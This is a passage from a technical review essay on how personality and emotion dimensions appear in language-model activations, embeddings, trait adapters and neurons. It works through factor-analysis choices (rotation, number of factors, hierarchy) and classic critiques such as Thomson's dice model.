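Geng and colleagues also tried prompts that named only the trait. On 220 scales for which every method worked, the correlation was 0.635 with these prompts and 0.775 with prompts that named both the character and the trait. The lower figure is the better estimate of what the model contributes, and it is still far above chance. But trait-only prompts also have a selection problem, because they gave usable vectors for only 255 of 402 scales. This was partly because the model often did not act out the harmful end. Of 54 scales with one morally worse end, 18 had too few usable examples of that end.

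PCA on the 385 vectors gave two large components. The first explains 37% of the variance and separates knowledgeable, diligent and precise from ignorant, lazy and vague. Geng and colleagues interpret it as competence. The second explains 22% and separates warm, friendly and forgiving from cold, unfriendly and vengeful. In 1968, Seymour Rosenberg and colleagues had found similar intellectual and social axes in people's judgements of how trait words are related.

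The match is impressive, given that nobody told the model how the traits were related. But Rosenberg's axes describe how people think about personality, so the match can't show that competence and warmth are the main ways in which people differ. The character ratings have the same limitation. Two random halves of the volunteers gave almost identical tables of correlations (0.998), so the impressions are very widely shared, but fictional characters do only what their writers imagine. If writers believe that cruel people are usually cunning, their villains will be both, and readers will rate them accurately as both. Geng and colleagues accept that they are measuring shared impressions and not true dispositions. They think the structure is latent in language and expect other models trained on human text to learn it too, as Shweder and D'Andrade probably would have.

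A further test comes closer to measuring agreement about individuals. Geng and colleagues recorded the model's activations on lines spoken by 256 characters who hadn't appeared in the extraction prompts, and measured how closely the activations matched each of the 385 trait vectors. They then compared the resulting profile of each character with the human ratings. The median correlation was 0.33, and the correlation was positive for 95% of characters. The dialogue contained almost no explicit trait words, so the model couldn't have relied on them.

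They estimated chance performance by shuffling the traits but not the characters, so a model could do better than chance by giving every character the same profile. This could happen if, for example, writers make most characters more brave than cowardly. Comparing each character's lines with the ratings of other characters would show how much of the model's performance depended on information about that character in particular.

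The failures suggest that the model responds to how a character talks. Little John's blunt lines led to a cold and selfish profile, although people rate him as a warm companion. A person who judged others only by their conversation would probably make similar mistakes.

### Structure from word embeddings

Researchers can also look directly at how a language model represents trait words, without using characters or role-play, as Cutler and Condon did in 2022. Each row of their data was a feature that the model had learned from text, rather than a person as in a normal personality study. Two adjectives correlated if they had similar values across the features. With 435 adjectives, the first three unrotated factors had congruence coefficients of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79 with those from people's ratings.

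Cutler and Condon don't consider it a problem that their method measures meaning instead of judgements of behaviour. They think the essence of the lexical hypothesis is that the two have the same structure. This goes beyond the two postulates described earlier, which say that important differences get words, but not that words with similar meanings describe qualities that occur in the same people. The two structures can differ, since tall people tend to be heavier but "tall" doesn't mean "heavy".

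Meaning and observation are less distinct in text than this example suggests. People write about what they have seen, so a model trained on enough text could learn that tall people are often heavy. A correlation between word representations can therefore reflect second-hand information about people, mixed with synonyms, stereotypes and habits of phrasing. Nobody can separate these sources using the representations alone.

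The method's weak results for neuroticism and openness may be more informative, because both factors appear in many English ratings. The ratings may contain information about people that word meanings don't supply, or the models of 2022 may have represented the words for these factors badly. Repeating the analysis with current models would help distinguish these explanations.

The 2025 study *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits* casts more doubt on embeddings. It counted how often words from the six clusters of trait adjectives described earlier occurred in a million Reddit comments. In most of the communities examined, a single cluster of negative words accounted for more than 83% of the adjectives, so the clusters barely distinguished one community from another. Sorting 50 standard Big Five adjectives by factor distinguished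 them better. For instance, words related to conscientiousness were most common in a community about ADHD, and words related to neuroticism were most common in one about marriage.

These counts measure what people discuss, which isn't necessarily what they are like. People with ADHD presumably write a lot about being organised because they find it difficult. The researchers also compared both sets of groups with 300 questionnaire items, and the Big Five had only a tiny advantage, with an average similarity of 0.312 against 0.308. When they clustered the questionnaire items, they recovered every Big Five dimension except extraversion.

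The study is good evidence that simple clustering of embeddings doesn't produce a useful set of traits. It is weaker evidence against Cutler and Condon, because clustering puts each word in one group, while factor analysis lets a word load on several factors. The most cohesive cluster included "unlovable", "unattractive", "incompetent" and "unintelligent", which all have a negative prefix as well as a negative meaning.

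### Emotion words before the first layer

Hollowell measured how much of the structure of emotions in Gemma depends on words alone. Before its first layer, Gemma looks up each token in a fixed table of embeddings, which gives a word the same numbers in every sentence. Hollowell averaged these embeddings over the same 205,200 stories and otherwise followed the usual emotion pipeline, so the results reflect which words a story contains but not their order or context.

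| | Embeddings only | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |
| Similarity between "joyful" and "happy" | 0.916 | 0.977 |
| First component and human valence ratings | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Second component and human arousal ratings | 0.18 | 0.67 |

The embeddings and layer 31 each gave a table of similarities between all pairs of emotions, and the two tables had a similarity of 0.882. Much of the structure is therefore already present in the stories' vocabulary. Even without the names of the emotions, a story about fear is likely to contain words such as "trembling", and a story about joy words such as "laughed".

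Hollowell concludes that the network must construct its representation of arousal, because arousal is nearly absent from the embeddings. That may be right, but the evidence comes only from the second component. Another component of the embeddings could match arousal better, as happens in Gemma's early layers.

Hollowell's test on ordinary documents uses tokens, rather than coordinates, as the observations. Some of the 0.907 match reported earlier would occur with any vectors, but Hollowell ruled out two other explanations. Subtracting each document's average, so that its topic couldn't create the agreement, lowered the figure only to 0.895. Excluding the tokens with the most extreme projections lowered it to 0.894.

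The 723 documents also weren't a random sample, because Hollowell searched 47,274 documents and kept complete token-by-token data only for those that activated each vector most. So the result applies to text with strong emotional content, or at least to text that strongly activates the vectors. The match could be better or worse in ordinary prose.

The same search suggests that the vectors do more than detect particular words. Even when a document contained the name of the emotion, the vector's highest activation fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. But at least 52% of the vectors peaked on tokens with no conceptual content. Gemma may be storing a summary of the passage at these points, or the peaks may have little to do with emotion. Either way, Hollowell's results concern how a model represents text about emotions. They don't show whether emotions that the model represents close together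 also occur together in its own behaviour.

### 2,500 conversations with one model

*Persona Cartography* (2026) uses a design much closer to the psychologists'. Its researchers had Llama 3.1 8B hold 2,500 conversations of 15 turns each with a simulated user. The user had one of 25 personalities and followed one of 100 scripts. After each conversation, the model answered 72 questions, each with a choice between two answers. The researchers then correlated the answers across conversations and ran a factor analysis, which gave four factors:

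- Tone
- Initiative
- Didacticism, or a tendency to teach
- Epistemic caution, or care about claiming to know things

None of these factors is a Big Five dimension, though tone may overlap with warmth. They seem a more natural description of how assistants differ between conversations. They had internal consistencies of 0.72 to 0.87 and partly replicated with other models.

Here a correlation means that two answers tend to occur after the same conversations, which is closer to a claim about behaviour than an angle between vectors. But all the conversations involved the same model, so the data are more like one person's diary for 2,500 days than a survey of 2,500 people. Correlations within one individual can be the opposite of those across individuals. For example, fast typists may make fewer mistakes than slow ones, even though each typist makes more mistakes when hurrying. Similarly, initiative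 and caution could be negatively correlated across one model's conversations even if the models with the most initiative were also the most cautious.

The questionnaire also has Shweder and D'Andrade's problem, because it records which descriptions the model chooses and doesn't directly measure what the model did. A model that picks "I take the lead" may also pick "I make suggestions" because the two statements are similar in meaning, whatever happened in the conversation. Offering two answers does avoid the tendency to agree with everything, which *Personality in weight space* found in a base model before any training on traits.

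The researchers also trained one adapter to give the model more initiative and another to give it less. The adapter for more initiative raised the model's score on the initiative factor. The adapter for less had a weaker and less specific effect, and both lowered the model's score on epistemic caution. Training can therefore change the scores, but they come from the same questionnaire. The training method also teaches a model to describe itself as having the trait, so a higher score could partly reflect a changed self-description.

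These factors also depend on a selected list. Someone had to write the 72 items, and a factor for humour could hardly appear unless several of them were about humour. The choice of users and scripts matters as much as the choice of items, because it determines what varies. If every simulated user had been polite, tone would probably have varied less and produced a smaller factor. In studies that use word lists, the choice of people to rate has a similar effect. When Peabody and Goldberg combined ratings of liked and disliked people, the size of the agreeableness factor changed.

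Geng and colleagues compared activations and found competence and warmth, while *Persona Cartography* compared conversations and found other factors. The two studies also used different items, models and analyses, so we can't conclude that the factors differ because one compared activations and the other conversations. A cleaner comparison would use one list of traits and one model, and correlate the traits once across activation coordinates and once across conversations.

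Romer and Revelle's ideal way to collect the second set of data was to have each observer continuously rate only one kind of behaviour, so that a rating of one trait couldn't influence the rating of another. They thought this was perhaps utopian, since every trait needs its own observer. It is practical with a language model, because researchers can save every conversation and have a separate judge, human or machine, rate each trait. A judge rating generosity could still infer it from kindness, so researchers would also need to count things that require little interpretation, such as how often the model asks a question, refuses a request or corrects the user.

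## How many axes to keep and which rotation to choose

After calculating the correlations, researchers still have to decide how many axes to keep and which way to point them. The correlations don't fully determine either choice, so two careful researchers can start from the same data and publish different dimensions.

### Shared and unique variance

Revelle (2025), in *Dimension reduction through factor analysis, principal components analysis and cluster analysis*, describes components as a model of observed variables and factors as a model of latent ones, which nobody measures directly. If $R$ is the table of correlations between $p$ items, PCA rewrites it exactly as

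$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{p}\lambda_j\,w_jw_j^{\mathsf T}$$

where $w_j$ is a component and $\lambda_j$ is its variance, also called its eigenvalue. The components divide up all the variance, including whatever is peculiar to a single item. The factor model separates that part:

$$R = LL^{\mathsf T} + U$$

Here $L$ is the table of loadings, with a row for each item and a column for each factor. $U$ has the items' unique variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the factors alone must account for every correlation between different items. An item's communality is the share of its variance that the factors account for.

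In the earlier one-factor example, "hard-working", "prepared" and "messy" had loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and −0.6. Squaring these gives communalities of 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36, so the factor accounts for about 50% of the total variance. PCA on the same three correlations gives a first component with 66% of the variance and loadings of 0.85, 0.82 and −0.77. The component's loadings for "hard-working" and "prepared" multiply to 0.69, which is higher than the words' correlation of 0.56 because the component includes some of each word's unique variance.

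Principal axis factoring, a common method of factor analysis, replaces the 1s on the diagonal of $R$ with estimated communalities and then proceeds much like PCA. The diagonal makes up a third of the entries in $R$ when there are three items but less than 1% when there are 134, which is why the two methods often give similar axes for long lists.

### Why every rotation fits equally well

With a single factor, as in Charles Spearman's work of 1904, there is nothing to rotate. The problem arises with several factors, a generalisation that the textbook chapter *Principal Axis Factoring* credits to Louis Thurstone in 1947. Let $T$ be any rotation, so that $TT^{\mathsf T}$ is the identity matrix. Replacing the loadings $L$ with $LT$ gives

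$$(LT)(LT)^{\mathsf T} = L\,TT^{\mathsf T}L^{\mathsf T} = LL^{\mathsf T}$$

The rotated factors predict exactly the same correlations as the original ones and leave the same unique variances. Rating more people can't help us choose between the two solutions, because both would fit any amount of data equally well.

Emotion research has a well-known example. In 1980 James Russell arranged emotion words in a circle, with valence and arousal as its axes. In 1985 David Watson and Auke Tellegen described mood with two other axes: positive affect, which runs from sluggish to excited, and negative affect, which runs from calm to afraid. Despite their names, these axes are at right angles to each other. They lie in the same plane as valence and arousal but are turned by about 45 degrees, as the table shows with eight idealised words.

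| Word | Valence | Arousal | Positive affect | Negative affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.80 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Excited | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Astonished | 0 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Afraid | −0.57 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Sad | −0.80 | 0 | −0.57 | 0.57 |
| Sluggish | −0.57 | −0.57 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Still | 0 | −0.80 | −0.57 | −0.57 |
| Calm | 0.57 | −0.57 | 0 | −0.80 |

Both pairs of columns predict a correlation of 0.45 between "happy" and "excited", and their predictions match for every other pair of words too. Evidence that one pair of axes is more basic must therefore come from outside the correlations.

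PCA gives a single answer because it adds the rule that the first axis must have as much variance as possible. When two components have nearly equal variance, this rule hardly constrains their directions, as happened with arousal in Gemma. The rule is also only a convention, because rotating the first two components within their plane changes how much variance each one has but not their total.

### Simple structure

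Thurstone's solution was to look for simple structure, a rotation in which each item loads strongly on one or a few factors and close to zero on the rest. Varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958, turns this into a score. If $l_{ij}$ is the loading of item $i$ on factor $j$, varimax finds the rotation that maximises

$$V = \sum_j\left[\frac1p\sum_i l_{ij}^4 - \Big(\frac1p\sum_i l_{ij}^2\Big)^2\right]$$

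Varimax chooses the rotation that maximizes the variance of the squared loadings on each factor, added up over the factors. This total is high when the factors have some large loadings and many near zero. Varimax keeps the factors at right angles, so it assumes that the underlying qualities are uncorrelated.

Oblimin drops that assumption and lets the factors correlate. In its most common form, it minimises the sum of $l_{ij}^2\,l_{ik}^2$ over all items and all pairs of factors, which would be zero if no item loaded on more than one factor. The model becomes $R = L\Phi L^{\mathsf T} + U$, where $\Phi$ holds the correlations between the factors. If the qualities are uncorrelated, oblimin usually gives much the same result as varimax, so it is the safer choice when nobody knows whether they are correlated.

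Both methods work best when the items form clusters, and emotion words may not. For the eight words above, the varimax score is 0.102 for valence and arousal, for positive and negative affect, and for every rotation in between. Adding one near-synonym each for "excited", "afraid", "sluggish" and "calm" raises the score for positive and negative affect to 0.137 and lowers the score for valence and arousal to 0.068, so varimax produces the positive and negative affect axes. Adding near-synonyms for the other four words instead would reverse the result. The choice of word list can therefore determine the rotation as well as the components.

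Adjective lists often have clusters because of how researchers selected the items. Norman, for example, dropped scales that fell between two factors. When Goldberg compared rotations with and without correlated factors, the scores agreed almost perfectly. This suggests that the choice between the two kinds of rotation matters little, but he used both to look for clusters in the same words.

### Rules for the number of factors

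Kaiser also proposed keeping every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because a component should explain more variance than a single standardised item, which has a variance of 1. The rule usually keeps too many components. In a finite sample, even unrelated items correlate slightly by chance, and these correlations push some eigenvalues above 1.

Cattell suggested the scree plot in 1966 and named it after the loose rock at the foot of a cliff. The researcher plots the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and looks for an elbow, where a steep drop turns into a gentle slope. The elbow is sometimes obvious, but often there are two or none.

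John Horn's parallel analysis, published in 1965, replaces the judgement by eye with a comparison to random data. A computer generates several hundred random data sets with the same number of items and cases as the real one and calculates the eigenvalues of each. The researcher keeps each component whose eigenvalue exceeds, for instance, 95% of the random eigenvalues at the same rank. With $p$ unrelated items and $N$ cases, the largest random eigenvalue is typically about $(1+\sqrt{p/N})^2$, so the threshold falls as the sample grows, and very small factors can pass in very large samples. Smyth and Johnson, in *Factor Analysis*, teach the method with a standard data set in which 2,800 people answered 25 personality items. The data set has five items for each of the Big Five traits, but parallel analysis suggests six factors.

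Another option is to keep only the factors that recur in new samples or with new words, as Saucier did. This is stricter than parallel analysis, which tests only whether a factor is larger than noise. But it favours the broadest factors, as his one-factor solution showed.

Cattell's questionnaire, first published in 1949, had 16 factors while others kept five, and none of these rules alone explains the difference. Twelve of the 16 came from his research on ratings, and he added four found only in questionnaire answers. He wanted many narrow factors and used oblique rotations, which let factors correlate. Tupes and Christal wanted factors that recurred across eight groups of people, a much stricter requirement. Later researchers had trouble reproducing all 16, so some of the disagreement was about evidence. The rest was about how much detail to keep, because a factor analysis of Cattell's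 own 16 scales gives about five broader factors.

### One hierarchy with several levels

If factors correlate, their correlations can go through the same analysis:

$$\Phi = L_2L_2^{\mathsf T} + U_2$$

The loadings $L_2$ show how the original factors combine into broader ones. Repeating this, or dividing each factor into narrower ones, gives a hierarchy.

| Number of dimensions | Dimensions |
|---|---|
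| 1 | A general factor that combines the socially desirable ends of all the others |
| 2 | Alpha (agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability) and Beta (extraversion, openness) |
| 5 | The Big Five |
| 10 | Two aspects of each, such as compassion and politeness for agreeableness |
| Dozens | Narrow facets such as orderliness or anxiety |

Digman, who proposed Alpha and Beta, argued that the Big Five had looked independent mainly because of the methods psychologists used. Varimax forces the factors to be uncorrelated, making $\Phi$ an identity matrix, so a study that stops at varimax can't find higher-order factors such as Alpha and Beta.

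The upper levels are the most disputed. Costa and McCrae couldn't reproduce Digman's two factors across three personality measures, although the five factors appeared in all of them. In two of the measures, conscientiousness grouped with extraversion and openness instead of agreeableness and emotional stability. Critics also argue that traits belonging to more than one factor can create correlations between factors that are otherwise independent. Warmth, for example, belongs partly to extraversion and partly to agreeableness, so a questionnaire with many warmth items will make those two factors correlate.

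The general factor could reflect people's wish to look good, which Digman thought might also explain Alpha. But a 2010 meta-analysis of 144,117 participants linked the general factor to supervisors' ratings of job performance, which a person's flattering self-description wouldn't directly affect. A supervisor who likes someone could still rate them higher on everything, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

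Two, five and ten dimensions can therefore all be accurate summaries at different levels of detail. A hiring manager who wants to predict punctuality will need narrower dimensions than a researcher comparing 16 languages. But some levels replicate much better than others, and a narrow dimension doesn't always fall within a single broader one.

### 134 trait adapters

*Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* applies factor analysis to the 134 adapters from the previous section. It is a draft dated 8 September 2026, with gaps for unfinished experiments, and no published version seems to have appeared by early December.

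Each adapter gives one trait to the model Qwen3.5 4B. Of the 134 traits, 100 are Goldberg's standard markers, 20 for each Big Five factor, and the other 34 come from the pool of 2,818 adjectives described earlier. A teacher model wrote a short description of each trait and then pairs of answers to the same 445 prompts. Each pair had one answer from a character with the trait and one from a character with the opposite trait, and the researchers trained the model to prefer the former. They then calculated how similar the 134 weight changes were to each other, which gave a table of correlations.

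Parallel analysis of this table requires a number of cases, but there are no cases in the usual sense because the correlations are computed across millions of weights that aren't independent of each other. *Factor analysis of the adapter Gram*, part of the project's public record, shows how much the result depends on the assumed number. The noise column uses the formula above.

| Assumed number of cases | Largest eigenvalue from noise | Factors kept |
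|---|---|---|
| 150 | About 3.8 | 5 |
| 300 | About 2.8 | 6 |
| 1,000 | About 1.9 | 8 |
| 1,528 | About 1.7 | 9 |
| 5,809 | About 1.3 | 12 |
| 20,000 | About 1.2 | 14 |

The project's reference figure is 1,528, an estimate carried over from an earlier set of adapters. Kaiser's rule would keep 18 axes. The eigenvalues begin 16.6, 14.3, 6.5, 5.0, 3.4 and 2.8, so someone reading a scree plot might well keep only two. The project chose five to compare them with the Big Five, and it acknowledges this. Parallel analysis of the trait vectors in Lu and colleagues' study would face the same difficulty, since activation coordinates aren't independent cases either.

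The project applied an oblimin rotation, then used Tucker's congruence coefficient, the cosine similarity between two sets of loadings, to measure how well each factor matched the Big Five. Psychologists conventionally treat a coefficient of 0.85 as a fair match and 0.95 as equivalence.

| Factor in the adapters | Closest Big Five factor | Congruence |
|---|---|---|
| Imagination | Intellect | 0.68 |
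| Warmth | Agreeableness | 0.66 |
| Competence | Conscientiousness | 0.57 |
| Arousal | Extraversion | 0.54 |
| Fearful withdrawal | Emotional stability | 0.41 |

None of the five reaches even a fair match, but the comparison is harsh. The project compared the adapters' loadings with an idealised target, in which a factor's 20 markers score 1 or −1 and the other 80 adjectives score exactly zero, rather than with loadings from people's ratings. Suppose a factor's markers all load 0.6 in size with the right signs, and the other adjectives' loadings scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. This factor would be very easy to recognise, but its congruence with the target would be only 0.83.

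The choice of traits has the opposite effect. Goldberg picked his markers because each belonged clearly to one of the five factors, so a list made mostly of them makes the Big Five very likely to reappear. The nine-factor solution seems mostly to subdivide the same content. Three of its factors match extraversion best, two agreeableness, two intellect, one conscientiousness and one emotional stability, though some of these matches are very weak.

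Some of the mismatch comes from rotation. The arousal factor matches extraversion but also has a congruence of −0.35 with emotional stability. Fearful withdrawal, scored so that high means unafraid, matches emotional stability at 0.41 and extraversion at 0.34. *Explore the chart*, the project's interactive site, interprets the two factors as a rotation of the plane that contains extraversion and emotional stability. If their loadings are about equally long and at right angles, turning both by 36 degrees would raise arousal's match with extraversion to roughly 0.64 and fearful withdrawal's match with emotional stability to roughly 0.53. Psychologists have long associated extraversion with positive affect and neuroticism with negative affect, so the adapters may have produced something like valence and arousal where the Big Five has extraversion and neuroticism.

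Rotation also changes how important the difference between desirable and undesirable traits appears. *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B* describes an earlier version of the study with only Goldberg's markers. Its first principal component explained 22.8% of the variance and ran from "careless" and "sloppy" to "steady" and "helpful", much like the general factor in people. The project measured this with a target that scores every desirable marker 1 and every undesirable one −1. A perfect Big Five factor has a congruence of $20/\sqrt{20\times100} = 0.447$ with that target, because it includes 20 of the 100 markers. The first factor's congruence was 0.82 before rotation, but no factor exceeded 0.57 after oblimin rotation. Lu and colleagues also named unrotated components. Rotating their leading components together might replace the Assistant component with several narrower ones without changing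 the total variance explained.

### Two control sets and the training text

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that many interpretability methods give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Their title refers to a brain-imaging study that used standard statistics and found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. They recommend testing each finding against explicit alternatives, which the adapter project did by training two control sets of 100 adapters.

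For the shuffled set, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in half of each trait's pairs, so the training had no consistent direction. *Factor analysis of the null arms* reports that parallel analysis kept no factors from this set at the reference sample size. For the permuted set, the researchers gave each trait name another trait's complete data. Parallel analysis kept eight factors, but the best match with any Big Five target was only 0.24. When they relabelled each adapter by the data it had learned from, the five factors matched the original ones at 0.98 or higher. This isn't an independent replication, because the training data and random starting point were the same. Retraining 40 traits from a different starting point was a better check, and each retrained adapter's nearest neighbour among the 134 originals was the one for the same trait.

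*Geometry*, another part of the project's site, reports that 11 principal components stand above the shuffled control and none above the permuted one, which it treats as the harder test. The zero is uninformative. Giving the adapters different names only reorders the rows and columns of the correlation table, which can't change its eigenvalues, so the comparison would have come out the same whatever the real structure was.

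The controls show that the factors come from consistent training data, but not whether the model adds anything to that data. In the forerunner, researchers tested this by passing the training answers through a small text-embedding model, subtracting the embeddings of the rejected answers from those of the preferred ones, and running the same factor analysis. The average congruence with the Big Five was 0.73 for the text and 0.75 for the adapters. The researchers concluded that the adapters reproduce the structure of their training text. A teacher model that had learned English trait words wrote that text, so the adapters could have inherited the Big Five from English vocabulary through the teacher. The draft on the 134 adapters doesn't include this comparison.

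To compare training with prompting, the researchers gave the unmodified model each trait description as a prompt and recorded its activations. Each of the five factors in the weights correlated with its counterpart in the activations at 0.81 or higher, without further rotation. After the best-fitting rotation, the traits' positions on the five factors matched with an $R^2$ of 0.74, compared with 0.54 for their positions on principal components. This suggests that the rotated factors are more stable than the components. But training and prompting used the same descriptions, so *Activation-space analyses* doesn't count the Big Five structure in the activations as a finding.

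### An empty region without a name

The researchers also looked for places on their five-factor map where no trait fell. The widest gap was centred on a direction 54.8 degrees from the nearest adapter, and they first interpreted it as a disposition that English has no word for. This would have been an interesting exception to the lexical hypothesis, and they tested it in three ways:

- They applied the same combination of traits to the prompted activations. The gap there was 47.8 degrees, while a random reshuffling of the combination gave 47.7.
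- They trained adapters for three words that seemed to fit the region, "cavalier", "blasé" and "insouciant". All three landed 66 to 87 degrees away, farther than existing adapters.
- They added the direction to the model and compared its behaviour with the personality profile the map predicted. The match was no better than for a random direction, and the model's text broke down.

The draft therefore withdraws the interpretation. *Behaviour and interventions*, from the same project, still reports a correlation of 0.81 between predicted and judged scores on the last test, compared with 0.74 in the draft. Both figures rest on five scores, so the difference means very little. The gap in the weights is real, but such a gap can appear because of how 134 words happen to spread out on a map that those words defined.

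### Whether a network has natural axes

Nothing in a table of ratings marks one rotation as the right one. A neural network might, because it is a machine with parts, and some of those parts could be natural axes. The obvious candidates are neurons, the individual units in the part of each layer called the MLP. In simplified form, a neuron calculates a number $a_i = \sigma(u_i\cdot r)$ from the current activation $r$, where $u_i$ is a fixed list of weights and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain, it then adds that number times one fixed vector $w_i$ to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer:

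$$r' = r + \sum_i a_i\,w_i$$

Researchers usually run PCA on the residual stream, whose coordinates aren't neurons. If we rotate the residual stream by $T$ and rotate every $u_i$ and $w_i$ to match, every neuron calculates the same number as before, because $(Tu_i)\cdot(Tr) = u_i\cdot r$. If we adjust the rest of the network the same way, its output stays the same too. The coordinates of the residual stream are therefore nearly as arbitrary as the axes of a factor analysis, although the training algorithm may favour some of them in practice.

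Rotating the neurons' values can change what the network computes, because $\sigma$ acts on each value separately. For example, if $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero, it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees to (1.41, 0), apply $\sigma$ and rotate back, we get (1, −1).

This helps only if single neurons mean something. Several studies from 2026 challenge the view, long held by most researchers, that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate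 "neuron poles" and estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in Qwen3 32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata calls these figures preliminary and says they depend on how one counts weak activations and what one considers a single thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to steam engines and other voyages.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This figure does not count neurons that activate on unrelated subjects in different texts. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both when the question is who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron's output is consistent,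 but a researcher who looked only at the texts that activate it would find an odd mixture.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of one Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. It also acknowledges that some neurons have several unrelated roles. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9% rise in error in 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. Nobody outside Goodfire seems to have tested the 90% estimate yet. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters points out that the findings may also depend on the choice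 of text, and suggests trials with nonsense, jailbreaks and patterns the model has never seen.

Even if the optimistic findings hold up, neurons won't directly replace the Big Five or the Assistant Axis. They are far too narrow, since a neuron for "John" is closer to a single word than to a dimension of personality. There are also too many of them. Qwen3 4B has 9,728 neurons in each layer but only 2,560 coordinates in its residual stream, so the neurons' output vectors can't all be at right angles to each other, as the axes of a rotation must be.

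The model's neurons could still help researchers choose between rotations. Varimax looks for axes on which only a few words have large loadings, so its choice depends on the word list. A researcher could instead look for axes that only a few neurons write to. Training fixed the neurons before anyone wrote a list, so adding near-synonyms wouldn't change how many neurons write to a given axis. It could change which axes are considered, because the list would still determine the plane or space in which they are rotated. If valence and arousal each depended on a small set of related neurons, while positive and negative affect each needed both sets, researchers would have a reason to prefer valence and arousal in that model that they couldn't get from a table of correlations.

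## Whether an axis is a cause or a summary

The argument from an axis to a real cause usually has three steps:

1. The same axis appears again with new people, new lists or new models.
2. It wouldn't keep appearing unless the items had a common source.
3. That source produces the behaviour.

There is good evidence that extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness recur under most changes to the word list. The evidence is weaker for the first component of the role vectors. Lu and colleagues found nearly the same component in three models but not in a fourth, Llama 3.1 70B, which is a close relative of Llama 3.3 70B. Its first component didn't clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the rest, and the default Assistant didn't fall at one end. This supports their advice to use the difference of means instead of the first component. Lu and colleagues called the axis the leading component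 of persona space in their original abstract, but only a direction in activation space in their abstract for the 2026 ICML conference.

### Thomson's dice

Even perfect recurrence wouldn't prove a common source. If a single factor accounts for the correlations among a set of tests, each correlation is the product of the two tests' loadings on that factor, so any two columns of the correlation table are proportional. Charles Spearman found roughly this pattern, called a hierarchy, in scores on mental tests, and took it as proof of a general ability used in every test. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to produce the same pattern with no general factor.

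Thomson treated a boy's score on a test as the total of a set of dice. Two tests correlate if some of the same dice count towards both. If they use $n_1$ and $n_2$ dice and share $c$ of them, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{c}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2}}$$

For example, two tests that use 20 and 21 dice and share five of them correlate at 0.244. Thomson's ten tests used 145 dice, of which 109 counted towards only one test each and 36 towards several. No die counted towards more than five tests, so nothing in the design resembled a general ability.

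Thomson threw the 145 dice 36 times to simulate testing 36 boys, then applied Spearman's criterion. If there is a general factor, the correlation between columns should be about 1 after correcting for sampling error. Thomson's averaged 1.04 (the correction can push it above 1), and a stricter version of the criterion gave 1.01. He also compared the theoretical correlations for his design with those for a design in which 19 dice counted towards every test. They differed by an average of 0.016, so he thought even 1,000 boys wouldn't be enough to distinguish the two designs.

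Thomson concluded only that Spearman's calculations couldn't distinguish general ability from overlapping smaller factors, not that general ability was a fiction. He admitted that he had arranged the overlaps deliberately, which makes his design less plausible as a theory of the mind. His objection to Spearman's criterion still holds, because the arrangement couldn't be detected with it.

In later work Thomson replaced the arrangement with chance. He supposed that the mind contains $N$ small elements, called bonds, and that test $j$ draws on a random share $p_j$ of them. Tests $j$ and $k$ then have $p_jp_kN$ bonds in common on average, and their expected correlation is

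$$r_{jk} = \frac{p_j p_k N}{\sqrt{p_jN\cdot p_kN}} = \sqrt{p_j}\,\sqrt{p_k}$$

This is exactly what a one-factor model predicts when the loadings are $\sqrt{p_j}$ and $\sqrt{p_k}$. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson had only cut general ability into pieces, since any bond can contribute to any test. The objection is fair for Thomson's later model but not for his 1916 dice model, in which no die counted towards more than half the tests. Whether general ability is one thing or thousands of pieces also matters to anyone trying to find it in the brain. According to *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), the two models are statistically indistinguishable but imply radically different accounts of how the brain works.

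The first component of the role vectors could have a similar origin. Reviewers and consultants might share a formal tone, consultants and tutors might both tend to give advice, and tutors and analysts might both tend to explain things. Overlaps like these could produce a strong component even if no single quality were shared by all the Assistant-like roles.

### Armstrong's metal boxes

Factor analysis can also give misleading axes when the data do have a few simple sources. Armstrong (1967), in *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis*, imagined a researcher called Tom Swift who has to classify 63 solid metal boxes. Swift takes 11 measurements of each box, including its volume, weight and surface area. Five of them (thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound) determine the other six by addition and multiplication.

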